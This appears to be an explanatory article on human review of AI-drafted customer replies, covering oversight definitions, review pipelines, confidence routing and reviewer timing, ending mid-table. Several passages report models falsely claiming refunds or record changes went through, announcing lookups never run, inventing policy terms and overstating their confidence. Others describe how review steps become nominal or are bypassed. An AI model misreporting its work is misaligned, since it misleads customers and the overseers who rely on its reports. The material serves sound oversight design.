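# Human review of language-model replies to customers, and what a reviewer can verify in seconds

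## The meanings of "human in the loop"

In human review of language-model replies, a person checks text that an AI system has written for a customer or patient. A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Shops, energy suppliers, clinics and public offices use these models to answer messages, and often say there is a "human in the loop". The phrase is decades older than the models, and companies now use it for at least five jobs. In some of them, the person has no part in the reply that a given customer receives.

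Suppose a customer tells an online shop that the kettle she bought five weeks ago leaks. She wants a refund and asks whether the shop can collect the kettle, since she has no car. The shop's software sends her message, her order record and the returns policy to a language model. Within seconds the model produces a draft, meaning a reply that nobody has sent yet, which apologises and promises a full refund within three working days. The draft goes to a reviewer, the employee who decides whether to send, edit or discard it. *Preparing your contact center for the human in the loop*, a guide from ASAPP, which sells AI to contact centres, describes a comparable screen on which an employee answers the software's questions. That screen shows a summary of the conversation, the transcript, the customer's account details and a Send button that also closes the ticket. The shop's reviewer reads the draft,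 finds it clear and polite, and clicks Send.

The draft misstates the policy, because the shop gives refunds only within 30 days and offers a repair after that. The model also made up the "three working days", which appear in neither the policy nor the order record. Researchers call this hallucination, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as "inaccurate or fabricated content presented as though it is factual". The draft also omits any answer about collection, and an omission leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong. The vendor ASAPP acknowledges such errors, at least in other vendors' products, writing in *Generative AI that's ready for enterprise-grade customer service* that most AI agents "hallucinate, miss policy details" and cannot explain their decisions.

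The reviewer did a plausibility check, which means judging whether a reply seems right without consulting anything else. Verification means comparing a claim in the draft with something that could show it to be false. Here it would have required two lookups (a lookup is one act of opening a record or source), one for the date of the order and one for the policy. The false promise is now an escaped error, an error that reaches the customer after review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or without looking for any, may have contributed. The shop could also have installed a guardrail, an automated check that flags or blocks a draft, for instance whenever the draft promises money. If the shop gave its reviewers only enough time to click, it would have a nominal review, a step that formally exists but in which the person cannot, or does not,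 affect the outcome.

### Where the phrase comes from

The loop was originally a feedback circuit, in which a controller compares a machine's state with the desired state, acts to reduce the difference, and compares again. During the Second World War, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners steering a power-driven gun responded to their aiming error. He hoped their responses would be regular enough to describe with the mathematics of automatic control. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) credits Tustin as the pioneer of such measurements and calls its own field "pilot-in-the-loop" analysis.

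In July 1967, NASA published *Man in the Loop* as part of the series *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*. Smith (1967) observed that early aircraft were unstable without the pilot, who was therefore as much a part of the control system as the rudder. Engineers represented the pilot with an equation that included a reaction delay, normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. The volume also covers simulation, in which engineers model the vehicle on a computer, build a mock cockpit and put a human test subject in it.

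In machine learning, the phrase came to mean that people help train the system. Most learning systems need examples that people have labelled, such as photographs with the pedestrians marked. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira et al., 2023) sorts the field by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system has control and typically selects the examples it is least certain about for people to label. In machine teaching, a human expert has control, and interactive machine learning falls between the two. Labelling also became a business. In 2018 the data-labelling company CrowdFlower renamed itself Figure Eight and described itself as "the essential Human-in-the-Loop AI platform" (quoted in *Crowd Flower is now Figure Eight*, Eponymous Pickle blog, 2018).

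Customer service adopted the term "human in the loop" soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the consultancy BCG advised companies to have their service staff "in the loop", meaning that an employee reads what the model has written before the customer does. BCG recommended this because a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. It also expected companies to need fewer such checks as they came to trust the systems.

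*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that in everyday office English, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop exists in order to act. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to using the phrase "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without explaining what the person does. Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor altogether for decision systems. Their criticism is fair for most loose uses of the phrase, but much less so when the phrase is narrowly defined.

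### Five jobs under one name

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the terms by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process can produce no effective output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override its output. The paper compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. For customer replies, a human in the loop must act on each reply before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches as replies go out at once and can step in. Under full automation, replies go out with nobody watching.

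Vendors' definitions are much wider. The software company Salesforce, in its training material *Use Human-in-the-Loop Practices in Your Business*, describes the human's part as being there at the right moments "to guide, edit, or approve what AI produces". Definitions like this are good evidence of how the industry uses the term, but not that the person catches any errors.

The use closest to the narrow definition is approving each reply. ASAPP's *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)* describes a product with an "Approver mode", in which a person "reviews each response before it goes to the customer". ASAPP recommends this pre-send review as a way to start. Cloudflare's developer documentation uses the phrase in much the same way. Its *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers ways of pausing a program for approval or input, and lists external communications among the operations that need oversight. Approval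 can also be selective. In the pattern that LiveKit's *Human in the loop voice agents* sets out for telephone systems, the software first assesses risk and confidence, then decides whether to involve a person. Whatever it rates as safe is fully automated.

Editing a suggestion looks similar on the screen, but here the employee handles the conversation and the model assists. *What is agent assist?* (Hu and Downie, 2024) describes tools that give service staff relevant information and common answers in real time. The employee may use the text, rewrite it or ignore it. BCG's example was Octopus Energy, an energy supplier whose software helps staff draft emails. BCG also said the application "already responds to a third of all customer inquiry emails", so it is unclear whether an employee had to release each one. Aalto University's course page *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes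 review from approval: "review checks quality, approval preserves authority". It classes a drafted support response as a case for review and reserves approval for sensitive actions, such as changing important records.

Escalation means handing a conversation from the model to a person. ASAPP also counts this among the settings of its human-in-the-loop product. Before the handover, no employee reviewed the replies before they were sent, so that part of the conversation was fully automated, or had a human on the loop if somebody was watching. The person who takes over also has to catch up on the conversation. Smith saw the same difficulty in cockpits, where a pilot must already be monitoring a loop actively if he is to interrupt it and perform in it, and could take as long as 15 to 30 seconds to adjust to a system's behaviour.

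"Human in the loop" can also mean an after-the-fact audit, which checks replies already sent, usually on a sample. Salesforce's table of examples does not distinguish this from pre-send review. In its marketing example, the human reviews social media posts "before posting". In its customer support example, the human reviews chat logs to make sure that the system solved people's problems, after the customers have received their answers. Baum and Laux treat this kind of periodic review as a delayed form of human on the loop, because it corrects the system's future behaviour but does not change the individual decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, adopts their scheme and classifies its own periodic reviews the same way.

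Labelling data is the form of human involvement furthest from the customer. A worker marks old messages as complaints or enquiries, or scores sample replies, and a later version of the model is trained on the results. The worker plays no part when that version answers the woman with the kettle, so her reply is fully automated unless someone else is reviewing or watching.

### A test that sorts them

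One question separates these jobs: can this person change this reply before this customer sees it?

| Job | What the person does | Can they change this reply in time? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each reply | Releases, edits or rejects a draft | Yes | Human in the loop |
| Editing a suggestion | Uses, rewrites or ignores a draft | Yes | Human in the loop |
| Taking over on escalation | Answers after the handover | Only replies after the handover | Full automation or human on the loop until then |
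| Auditing a sample | Reads replies already sent | No | Human on the loop only in Baum and Laux's wider sense |
| Labelling data | Supplies examples for training | No | Full automation, unless someone else reviews or watches |

In one sense of "human in the loop", a person must approve each reply before it goes out, however long that takes. An email held overnight until a clerk clicks to send it meets this definition, but a chat message that a supervisor reads five seconds after it was sent does not.

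Even when a reviewer can change a reply before it is sent, it matters what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Suppose the software shows each draft for ten seconds and then sends it unless somebody objects. If the reviewer steps away, every draft goes out, whereas drafts that require approval would wait. Baum and Laux use this difference to distinguish a gate, where the system acts if a human approves, from a switch, where a human has a limited time to veto.

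A supervisor with twenty live chats on one screen is on the loop. If each chat produces a reply every 40 seconds, a new reply appears every two seconds on average, and each has reached its customer by the time the supervisor reads it. The supervisor can take over a chat before the next reply, but the test concerns the current one. If the company reconfigured the software so that every reply waited for the supervisor's click, the supervisor would be in the loop, but would have no more attention to divide among the chats than before. Baum and Laux similarly argue that people who must approve every decision, but do so without judgement, are a necessary part of the process and still oversee nothing.

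By this test, some arrangements put a human in the loop for only part of a reply. ASAPP's *Getting from escalation to collaboration* proposes that staff act as advisers rather than "gatekeepers or escalation points". The model stays in the conversation, and when it lacks information, the policy is ambiguous or it needs an authorisation, the software sends an employee a specific question. An employee who answers "yes, refund her" changes the reply before the customer sees it. But unless the company also switches on Approver mode, the employee need not see any of the reply, including the sentence that tells the customer the decision.

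A manager who wrote the returns policy but doesn't read the replies influences every reply without being able to change any before it reaches the customer. Baum and Laux count people who set limits in advance as a form of human on the loop, which they call anticipatory, if those people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. A rule that nobody can revisit during the system's life is part of its design. Under the narrower meaning of human on the loop, someone who watches and can step in, the manager doesn't qualify whether or not those conditions are met.

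*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that Presto, a Californian restaurant-technology company, had people in the loop of its drive-through system but told investors that it did not. This is the reverse of the usual confusion. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In September 2022 Presto began installing units of its product, Presto Voice, that used Presto's own speech recognition. The software turned a customer's spoken order into text and showed it to off-site workers, including some in the Philippines and India. In this original version, a worker entered every order, and the software then read a confirmation back to the customer. Presto began piloting a more advanced version in June 2023, but workers still entered about 70% of its orders until at least December of that year.

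Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto filed five registration statements claiming that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Executives used more exact terms internally. One wrote in January 2022 that "with HITL" (humans in the loop), accuracy was "not a major concern". A year later, another objected that Presto was quoting accuracy figures to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

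The off-site worker clearly meets the test. In the original version, no confirmation could reach the customer until the worker had entered the order, and the worker composed that order from a transcript, which is more than reviewing a draft. Restaurant staff were the escalation route, stepping in when an order went wrong. The SEC's case was about disclosure, so it doesn't show how much the off-site workers improved the orders.

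*Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reported that Presto sold its assets in December 2024 and that the business continues as Presto Phoenix. Before the sale, Presto launched a version of its system called "Pure AI". In the press release, Presto described it as working "without humans-in-the-loop", although it still passed orders it could not process to restaurant staff. ASAPP sells the same handover as a setting of its Human-in-the-Loop Agent.

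## Where a review step sits in the pipeline

A reviewer can change a reply before the customer sees it only if the software pauses for the reviewer's decision. This pause comes late in the pipeline, after the software has chosen what the model reads, the model has written a draft, and a rule has determined whether the draft needs human review.

### From the message to the log

When the woman with the leaking kettle writes in, the shop's software first retrieves her order record and the policy text that seems relevant. Zendesk's *About auto assist* describes this stage for a tool that drafts replies in Zendesk's help-desk software. The tool relies mainly on help-centre articles and procedures, which are the company's instructions for handling a type of request. If it finds neither, it uses similar tickets that staff have already solved, so an exception a colleague once made for a loyal customer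 could affect the reply to someone else. Salesforce's *Give Your Reps an AI-Powered Boost with Service Replies* warns that inaccuracies in a company's knowledge base can carry over into its replies. A reviewer who checks such a draft against the same inaccurate page won't find the error.

The model then writes the draft and may also propose actions, such as a refund. Developers call such a proposal a tool call because another program carries out the action. Guardrails run next. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, separates checks on the customer's message, the final reply and individual tool calls. If several models work in a chain, the check on the final reply runs only for the model that produces it. That check wouldn't cover a refund requested by an earlier model, so OpenAI advises putting a guardrail on the refund tool.

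A routing rule now sends the draft either to the customer or to a reviewer. In pseudocode, a simplified program meant for human readers, the shop's whole sequence might look like this:

```
when a message arrives:
    facts = retrieve(order record, policies)
    draft = model writes reply and proposes actions
    flags = guardrails(draft, facts)

    if not needs_review(message, draft, flags):
        release(draft)
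        stop

    save(message, facts, draft, flags)
    ask a reviewer for a decision
    decision = wait up to 4 hours

    if decision is "approve":   release(draft)
    else if decision is "edit": release(edited draft)
    else:                       hand over to a colleague
                                # rejected, or nobody answered
    log(draft, decision, reviewer, time)

release(draft):
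    run each action in the draft
    if any action fails: hand over to a colleague
    else: send the text and log it
```

Two choices in this program are easy to get wrong. If a draft needs review, the program sends it only after a reviewer explicitly approves or edits it. With or without review, the program issues a refund before sending the text that mentions the refund.

### How the software waits

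A reviewer may be away when a decision is needed, so the program needs a way to wait without running the whole time. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building AI agents, describes the usual solution. The software saves its state, including the conversation and the proposed action, to a database and halts. Once the reviewer decides, the software loads the saved state and continues. Cloudflare offers a version that can wait for months.

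LangChain gives the reviewer up to four options: approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond in place of the tool. Responding is meant for when the model's output is a question for a person. If a reviewer instead refuses a refund by responding "no, she is past the 30 days", the software passes that message to the model as the result of a successful tool call.

When LangChain's software resumes after a review, it applies the routing rule again. If the rule no longer requires review, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the action, even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose the shop reviews refunds only once the day's total has passed £1,000. A refund requested at five in the afternoon waits overnight, and the reviewer rejects it at nine the next morning. By then the total is back to zero, so the shop pays the refund. LangChain therefore tells developers that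 the rule must give the same result for the same call. It also warns that if a reviewer submits several answers together and one is invalid, the other actions can run while still appearing as pending, in which case answering them again runs them twice.

The approval step does not require a human. OpenAI says "a person or policy" can decide during the pause, and its sample program for cancelling an order prints "Approval required" and then approves the request on the next line. That is a reasonable placeholder in a tutorial, but a company that left it in place would have an approval step in its code without anyone reviewing the requests.

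### When nobody answers

If the reviewer never responds, the software can send the draft, hold it or hand it to somebody else. If it sends the draft, the customer gets a reply that nobody approved. Products have different defaults, and some leave the choice to whoever builds the workflow.

n8n's *Production AI Playbook*, a guide from a maker of workflow software, explains that when the time limit expires, the workflow "continues with no approval data attached". The next step has to interpret that absence. n8n recommends three branches, and the software should check whether any response exists before it checks what the response was. A developer who writes only "if rejected, stop; otherwise send" has built a system that sends every draft the reviewer never opened. With the time limit switched off, n8n keeps the workflow waiting.

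IBM's *Suspend and resume workflow runs* describes a default that rejects late approvals. The limit is at most 25 days, after which the workflow cannot resume. Temporal, whose software runs long processes of this kind, sets a five-minute limit in its sample program. An expense-claim example in Cloudflare's documentation waits up to seven days for approval, then processes the claim without checking that an approval came back. A later example on the same page treats an empty answer as a timeout and stops. If timeouts do return an empty answer, a developer who copied only the earlier example would be treating a missing reply as approval.

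If nobody reviews a draft in time, holding it protects the customer from a false promise but also leaves them without a reply. For customer-facing work, n8n suggests escalating to a manager, while for internal processes it considers "don't send" the safer choice. For cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises systems to "fail closed", which means blocking the action if review times out or becomes unavailable. Escalation ensures that drafts are reviewed only if the manager's queue doesn't send them on timeout either. n8n advises testing what happens when the reviewer is on holiday, which a company can do by leaving one draft unreviewed.

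### Which drafts wait

Companies place the review step in four main ways.

| Placement | Drafts that wait | How a wrong reply gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft | All of them | The reviewer approves it |
| By topic or risk | Those that match a written rule | The error is in a topic the rule leaves out |
| By model confidence | Those with low scores | The model is confident and wrong |
| Sample after sending | None | Nothing stops it |

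Staff can review every draft, as in Salesforce's Service Replies, where they post a suggestion as it stands, change it or mark it as unhelpful. This is the only placement in which a person could catch any given error before it reaches a customer, but it takes the most staff time. n8n suggests that if a reviewer approves 99% of drafts, the company can probably automate the step and spot-check periodically. But that approval rate could reflect a careless reviewer rather than good drafts.

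Rules about topic or risk take less effort to apply and are easy to inspect. The support system in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) hands a conversation to a person when the case needs authority or actions beyond its scope, when the customer asks for an operator, or when a dispute remains unresolved. Software rules can also depend on the details of an action. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* lets developers require approval every time or write a function that checks whether each call needs it, so a shop could review only refunds above £50. The kettle draft might skip review under that rule because the kettle cost £39. It might also skip review if the rule covers only refunds the software is about to issue, and not messages that promise one.

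Reviewing a sample of replies after they are sent helps find patterns of error. If 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain one of them on average. The shop can write to that customer, but the other 19 will keep their wrong answers unless somebody recognises the pattern and searches for the rest.

### Routing by confidence

Confidence routing is meant to focus the reviewer's time on the drafts most likely to be wrong. Databricks' *What tools are best when AI outputs need human approval*, a vendor's page, recommends automatically approving outputs above a confidence threshold, sampling those with medium confidence, and fully reviewing any that are low-confidence or high-risk.

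The threshold for review can be based on costs. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the cost of a person's time with the cost of acting on a wrong answer. If a draft has probability *p* of being right, sending it without review costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of an error) on average, while review costs the same for every draft. Review is cheaper when *p* is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). If review costs £1 and a false promise costs £20, the shop should review every draft that is less than 95% likely to be right. The formula assumes that review removes the error. If reviewers caught only half the errors, the threshold would fall to 90%, because each review would prevent fewer errors on average.

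This depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 200 drafts a confidence of 95%, about 190 of them are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. A bin with 40% of the answers, 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the error.

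*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a low calibration error is not enough for routing. The scores must also separate right drafts from wrong ones. If 90% of a shop's drafts are right and the model scores every one at 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help in choosing which drafts to read.

If the model scores its false promise to the kettle customer at 97%, the draft clears the 95% threshold and no reviewer sees it. The reviewer's queue fills with drafts that scored lower, many of them correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a model that overstates its accuracy by ten points effectively lowers a 95% threshold to 85%. Sending a draft with an 85% chance of being correct costs the shop £3 on average, compared with £1 for a review.

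Recent measurements suggest that such overconfidence is common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on finance questions whose answers were in a folder of documents, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more. That figure fell to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that accepted more answers as right. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above, though 17% were wrong, so a pipeline with a threshold of 90 would have sent them all without review. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better on the same task, and answers in its top confidence band were right about as often as it stated.

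Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, measured what share of decisions a company could automate while keeping 95% of the automated ones correct. With any of five general language models, the company could automate none. Each model gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of its answers. Fewer than 95% of those answers were right, and no confidence threshold can separate answers with identical scores. With a small model that Jothi had trained and calibrated for such decisions, the company could automate 76%. These were narrow decisions, such as which department should handle a ticket, and free-text replies are harder to score. Calibration did not carry over reliably to new material. On a test of recognising what support customers wanted, a larger model in the same family gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence above 0.8, but only 88.3% of those were right.

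Other results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found two that were better calibrated than its human tester, although the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models reported similar confidence in their right and wrong answers, and higher confidence when an answer was presented as their own rather than the user's. That is a poor sign for systems where a model scores its own draft. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that self-reported confidence was the best signal available in school grading, but only about 11% to 20% of grades qualified for automation at a 5% error rate.

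Some systems have no explicit threshold and let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, telling each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when that accuracy was about 53%, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half at about 91%. A company that switched between them to save money could greatly change how much its staff review without changing any rules. Training improved the models' decisions. A model taught to work through the costs made almost perfect choices when it received the accuracy figure, but its score fell to about 84% when it had to estimate the accuracy itself.

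The evidence favours confidence routing with a score that the company has tested on its own labelled tickets. It gives little support to acting on a general model's rating of its own confidence. Even a well-tested score will miss some errors if it depends on how closely the draft agrees with the retrieved sources, because a draft based on an outdated policy will score well.

Zendesk instead uses confidence scores to decide which drafts an employee sees. Its software hides low-scoring drafts, and the employee can write the reply alone or ask for a suggestion anyway. An employee still sees a wrong draft if it has a high score, but staff may come to assume that a draft is right because the software showed it.

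### Approving words and approving actions

Sending the reply "I have refunded you" does not issue a refund. That takes a separate call to the payment system, which may have failed or never happened. *trajectory-judge* (2026) built a simulated refund desk in which the text of a reply changes no record, and observed that prose has no effect on the world, "only on the customer". A false claim in the reply therefore leaves every record looking correct, and a reviewer who reads only the reply can't tell whether the refund is in the records.

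Models make false claims often enough to matter. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company, with software that blocked every attempted change. In 290 of 2,304 answered runs, the main violation was a false claim, typically that a change had gone through when the system had refused it. In 10 of 57 runs of one task, models told a clinic that a patient's allergy record was up to date after the system had rejected the correction. The tasks contained deliberate traps, so these rates do not predict how often a shop's system would fail. Results also varied by model. In 18 runs on refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra had no violations of any kind, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 12.

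Sadon and colleagues did not count a claim as false if the model sent the message and the change together, before any result could show that the change had failed. That is a reasonable way to judge the model, but the customer still gets a false statement. The pseudocode avoids this by waiting for the refund's result before it sends the text. Sadon and colleagues also advise companies to treat "done" as a claim, by recording the results of tool calls outside the model and checking the system afterwards.

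Sometimes the model never attempts the action it announces. In a test conversation from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a customer wanted to return boots, and the model Muse Glimmer 30B announced a lookup or validation in seven replies in a row without running one. Nearly half of that model's customer-service conversations contained no tool call, while all of Qwen 3.8 27B's contained at least one, so the fault was specific to the model under that test's rules. A reviewer who read only the sentence "I'll retrieve your account details now" could have found nothing wrong with it.

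For a reviewer to approve an action, the pipeline has to pause the tool call. In n8n's example, the reviewer sees that the agent is about to call "Send_Contract", with buttons to approve or decline. A reviewer can't judge much from a tool's name, and Cloudflare recommends showing exactly what the action will do, in full detail. For a refund, that means at least the order, the amount and the account receiving the money. A reviewer who approves the refund has not checked the reply, which can still give the wrong amount or an invented date.

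### What the reviewer sees

Zendesk's drafting tool puts its suggestion where the employee would otherwise type. According to Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, the employee can approve, edit or dismiss the suggestion. The reason for it appears only when the employee hovers over an icon. Employees with the right permission can see the source only if it was a procedure, a public help-centre article or a similar solved ticket. The tool can also draw on internal articles and connected document stores, but it does not display those. An employee may therefore have to approve a sentence without being able to open its source.

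Zendesk's tool sometimes suggests a macro, a ready-made reply that may carry an attachment. Employees can't preview the attachment before approving the macro, so they may send a customer a file they haven't seen. They can remove a suggested action but can't edit it. Administrators can let some actions run without approval, usually ones that gather information, but changes such as refunds still need approval in most cases. Approved replies and actions go out under the employee's name, while the software marks automatic actions as its own.

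n8n recommends showing the customer's original message beside the draft, and for reviews in other channels it adds the confidence score and any flags. For the kettle, the useful additions would be the order date and the 30-day rule. With both on the screen, the reviewer could verify the refund promise without opening anything.

The log is the last stage. n8n advises companies to record who decided, when, and what content they reviewed. Cloudflare's sample audit table records the person, the time and an optional reason, but the only decisions it accepts are "approved" and "rejected", so it cannot record an edit or a timeout. It also has no column for the draft's text or the records the reviewer opened. The kettle reply would appear there as approved by a named employee, just as if the employee had checked the order date.

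## How long a check takes and how long the customer waits

How long a reviewer can spend on a draft depends on the channel and the number of staff. Customers will wait hours for an email, perhaps a minute in live chat and about a second on the telephone. Verifying the kettle reply properly would take about two minutes. A company could do that for every email but not for every chat message, and on the telephone it has no time to review anything.

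### How long customers wait

The usual figures for email response times are targets. According to Stealth Agents' *Customer Support Data*, a vendor's page, Zendesk rates a response within 12 hours as good, within four hours as better and within one hour as best. Messages in a clinic's patient portal probably allow similar delays, because patients don't wait in the portal for an answer. Even the one-hour target leaves time for a two-minute check if a reviewer is free.

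Live chat is much faster. Comm100's *Live Chat Benchmark Report 2025* (2025), which draws on the vendor's records of more than 220 million interactions, found that customers in 2024 waited an average of 23.6 seconds for first contact with an employee and then 44.8 seconds for a response to each message. Average response times by industry ranged from 39.8 seconds in online gambling to 90.8 seconds in travel and hospitality. Another vendor's report, LiveChat's *Customer Service Report*, puts the average first response at 35 seconds.

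It is harder to say how much longer customers would tolerate waiting than how long they wait now. In Comm100's data, the few sites with waits of over two minutes had the highest satisfaction, at 82.5%, compared with 79.6% for sites with waits under 30 seconds. But telecommunications companies had both the longest average wait, 113 seconds, and the lowest satisfaction, 67%. Satisfaction scores also leave out most customers. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found no survey response in 84% of the chat sessions it analysed, and people who gave up waiting may be especially unlikely to answer.

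The effect of delay seems to build gradually. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. Each doubling of the first wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, with most of the loss in the slowest fifth of waits. The paper also cites a laboratory study by Tan and colleagues, in which people who waited two seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did. Neither study involved customers waiting for help with a faulty product, who may be less patient.

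Pre-send review also rules out streaming, where the customer watches the text appear as the model writes it, because the customer would start reading before the reviewer had seen the whole reply. Without streaming, replies could look worse to customers. When Chen and colleagues compared votes on identical stored texts, leaving out ties, the texts won 57% of the time when streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. A company could avoid this problem by revealing an approved reply gradually.

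In contact-centre chats, a delay by either side slows the other. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) used a statistical model of these chats to estimate that when an employee takes one standard deviation longer over a message, the customer's probability of responding falls by 4.6%, and customers who do respond take longer. Slow checks would therefore tend to keep chats open longer, so each employee would have more to handle at once.

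Employees already gain time by asking customers to wait. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* reports that most of employees' long pauses came after a message such as "Would you mind holding on for a few minutes while I check". Software could send the same message while a draft waits for review. This is reasonable for one difficult question, but a customer who got the message before every reply would be better off with email.

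As a rule of thumb, a caller will accept about a second of silence. The exact figure hardly matters, because a reviewer can read only about four words in one second and 20 in five. Presto's off-site workers acted before the customer heard a confirmation, but they were entering a short food order, which is quicker than checking a paragraph. A company that uses speech can ask the caller to hold while a person approves a refund. It can also have somebody listen in, which puts a human on the loop.

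### How long a check takes

Suppose the kettle customer's message has 60 words and the draft has 120. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the message and the draft once takes 45 seconds. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 36 to 62 seconds. People reading English as a second language are slower, so the check may take longer if a company's reviewers work abroad.

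An average reader covers about 40 words of the 180-word draft in ten seconds. Reading all of it in that time would require a speed of 1,080 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues explaining why nobody can read at more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

Looking for mistakes can be slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes two old tests in which students had to mark the word that didn't fit in each short paragraph. First-year students averaged 212 words a minute on one test, and students on the other averaged 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, the kettle message and draft would take 51 to 83 seconds. The texts were fairly difficult, though, and students reached about 309 words a minute on an easier test of the same kind. For a plainly written email, 45 seconds is a fair estimate.

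So far the reviewer has only checked that the draft is plausible. Verifying it takes four lookups: the order date, the 30-day rule, how long a refund takes, and whether the shop collects faulty goods. If each takes 20 seconds, they add 80 seconds, for a total of 125. The 20 seconds is an assumption, and it affects the total more than the reading speed does. At 10 seconds per lookup the total is 85 seconds, and at 40 seconds it is 205.

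Chat messages are usually shorter than emails, and a reviewer can read a 30-word reply in about eight seconds. But looking up an order date takes as long for a short reply as for a long one. With two lookups, checking the 30-word reply would take 48 seconds, slightly longer than the average customer in Comm100's data waited for a response.

| Channel | Usual wait | What fits into it | Can a person review every reply before it goes out? |
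|---|---|---|---|
| Email and portal messages | Hours | Reading and lookups | Yes, with enough staff |
| Live chat | About 45 seconds | About 180 words of reading, or a short reply and one lookup | Yes for plausibility; verification often needs a holding message |
| Speech | About a second | About four words | No |

### The pace of live chat at Alibaba

Customer-service employees at the Chinese retailer Alibaba have little time for each message. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed 2.56 million chats from around the time of a trial of an AI drafting assistant. In an average chat, the employee sent 11.7 messages with reply delays totalling 171 seconds, which works out at about 15 seconds a message. Employees were handling 2.7 chats at once, and their messages averaged 16 Chinese characters, or roughly ten English words.

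The division is rough because employees often send several messages in a row, while Ni and colleagues counted one delay per round, from the customer's first message to the employee's first reply. In an example chat from the paper, an employee sends five messages and has a single delay of 6.5 minutes. Dividing gives 78 seconds a message, although the customer waited 6.5 minutes for a reply. The 15 seconds therefore understates how long customers waited. It also doesn't measure attention, since employees spent part of each delay on other customers.

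The average chat lasted 466 seconds, and the employee's messages in it came roughly 40 seconds apart. With 2.7 chats open, the employee sent a message in one of them about every 15 seconds. That time had to cover reading what the customer wrote, looking things up and typing, so a single 20-second lookup would put the employee behind.

Ni and colleagues also report how long employees took to decide on the assistant's suggestions. Across five groups of employees, sorted by past customer ratings, the average ranged from 6.1 to 7.7 seconds. At Brysbaert's reading speed for English, an employee could read 24 to 31 words in that time. It is too short for a 20-second lookup, although an employee might already have had the order open.

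### Staffing 600 drafts an hour

Suppose the shop's model writes 600 drafts an hour and a person reviews each one. If each check takes ten seconds, the checks add up to 6,000 seconds of work an hour, which occupies about 1.7 reviewers. Sixty-second checks occupy ten reviewers, and the full 125-second check occupies about 21. These figures assume that reviewers take no breaks and never wait for a draft.

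Drafts arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't use idle time to check drafts that haven't arrived yet. At the usual volume of 600 drafts an hour, ten reviewers doing sixty-second checks could therefore never catch up after a burst. Eleven can check 660 an hour, so they would clear a backlog of 20 drafts in 20 minutes. If volume rises to 630 an hour, the same backlog takes 40 minutes. At 650 it takes two hours, and another burst will probably arrive before then.

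Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for this called Erlang C. It gives the average wait as

chance that all reviewers are busy × time per check ÷ number of spare reviewers

If 600 drafts arrive an hour and each takes 60 seconds to check, then on average ten of eleven reviewers are busy and one is spare. There is a 68% chance that all eleven are busy when a new draft arrives, so the average wait is 41 seconds (0.68 × 60 seconds ÷ 1 spare reviewer). The wait grows without limit as the average number of spare reviewers approaches zero.

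| Reviewers | Drafts an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|---|
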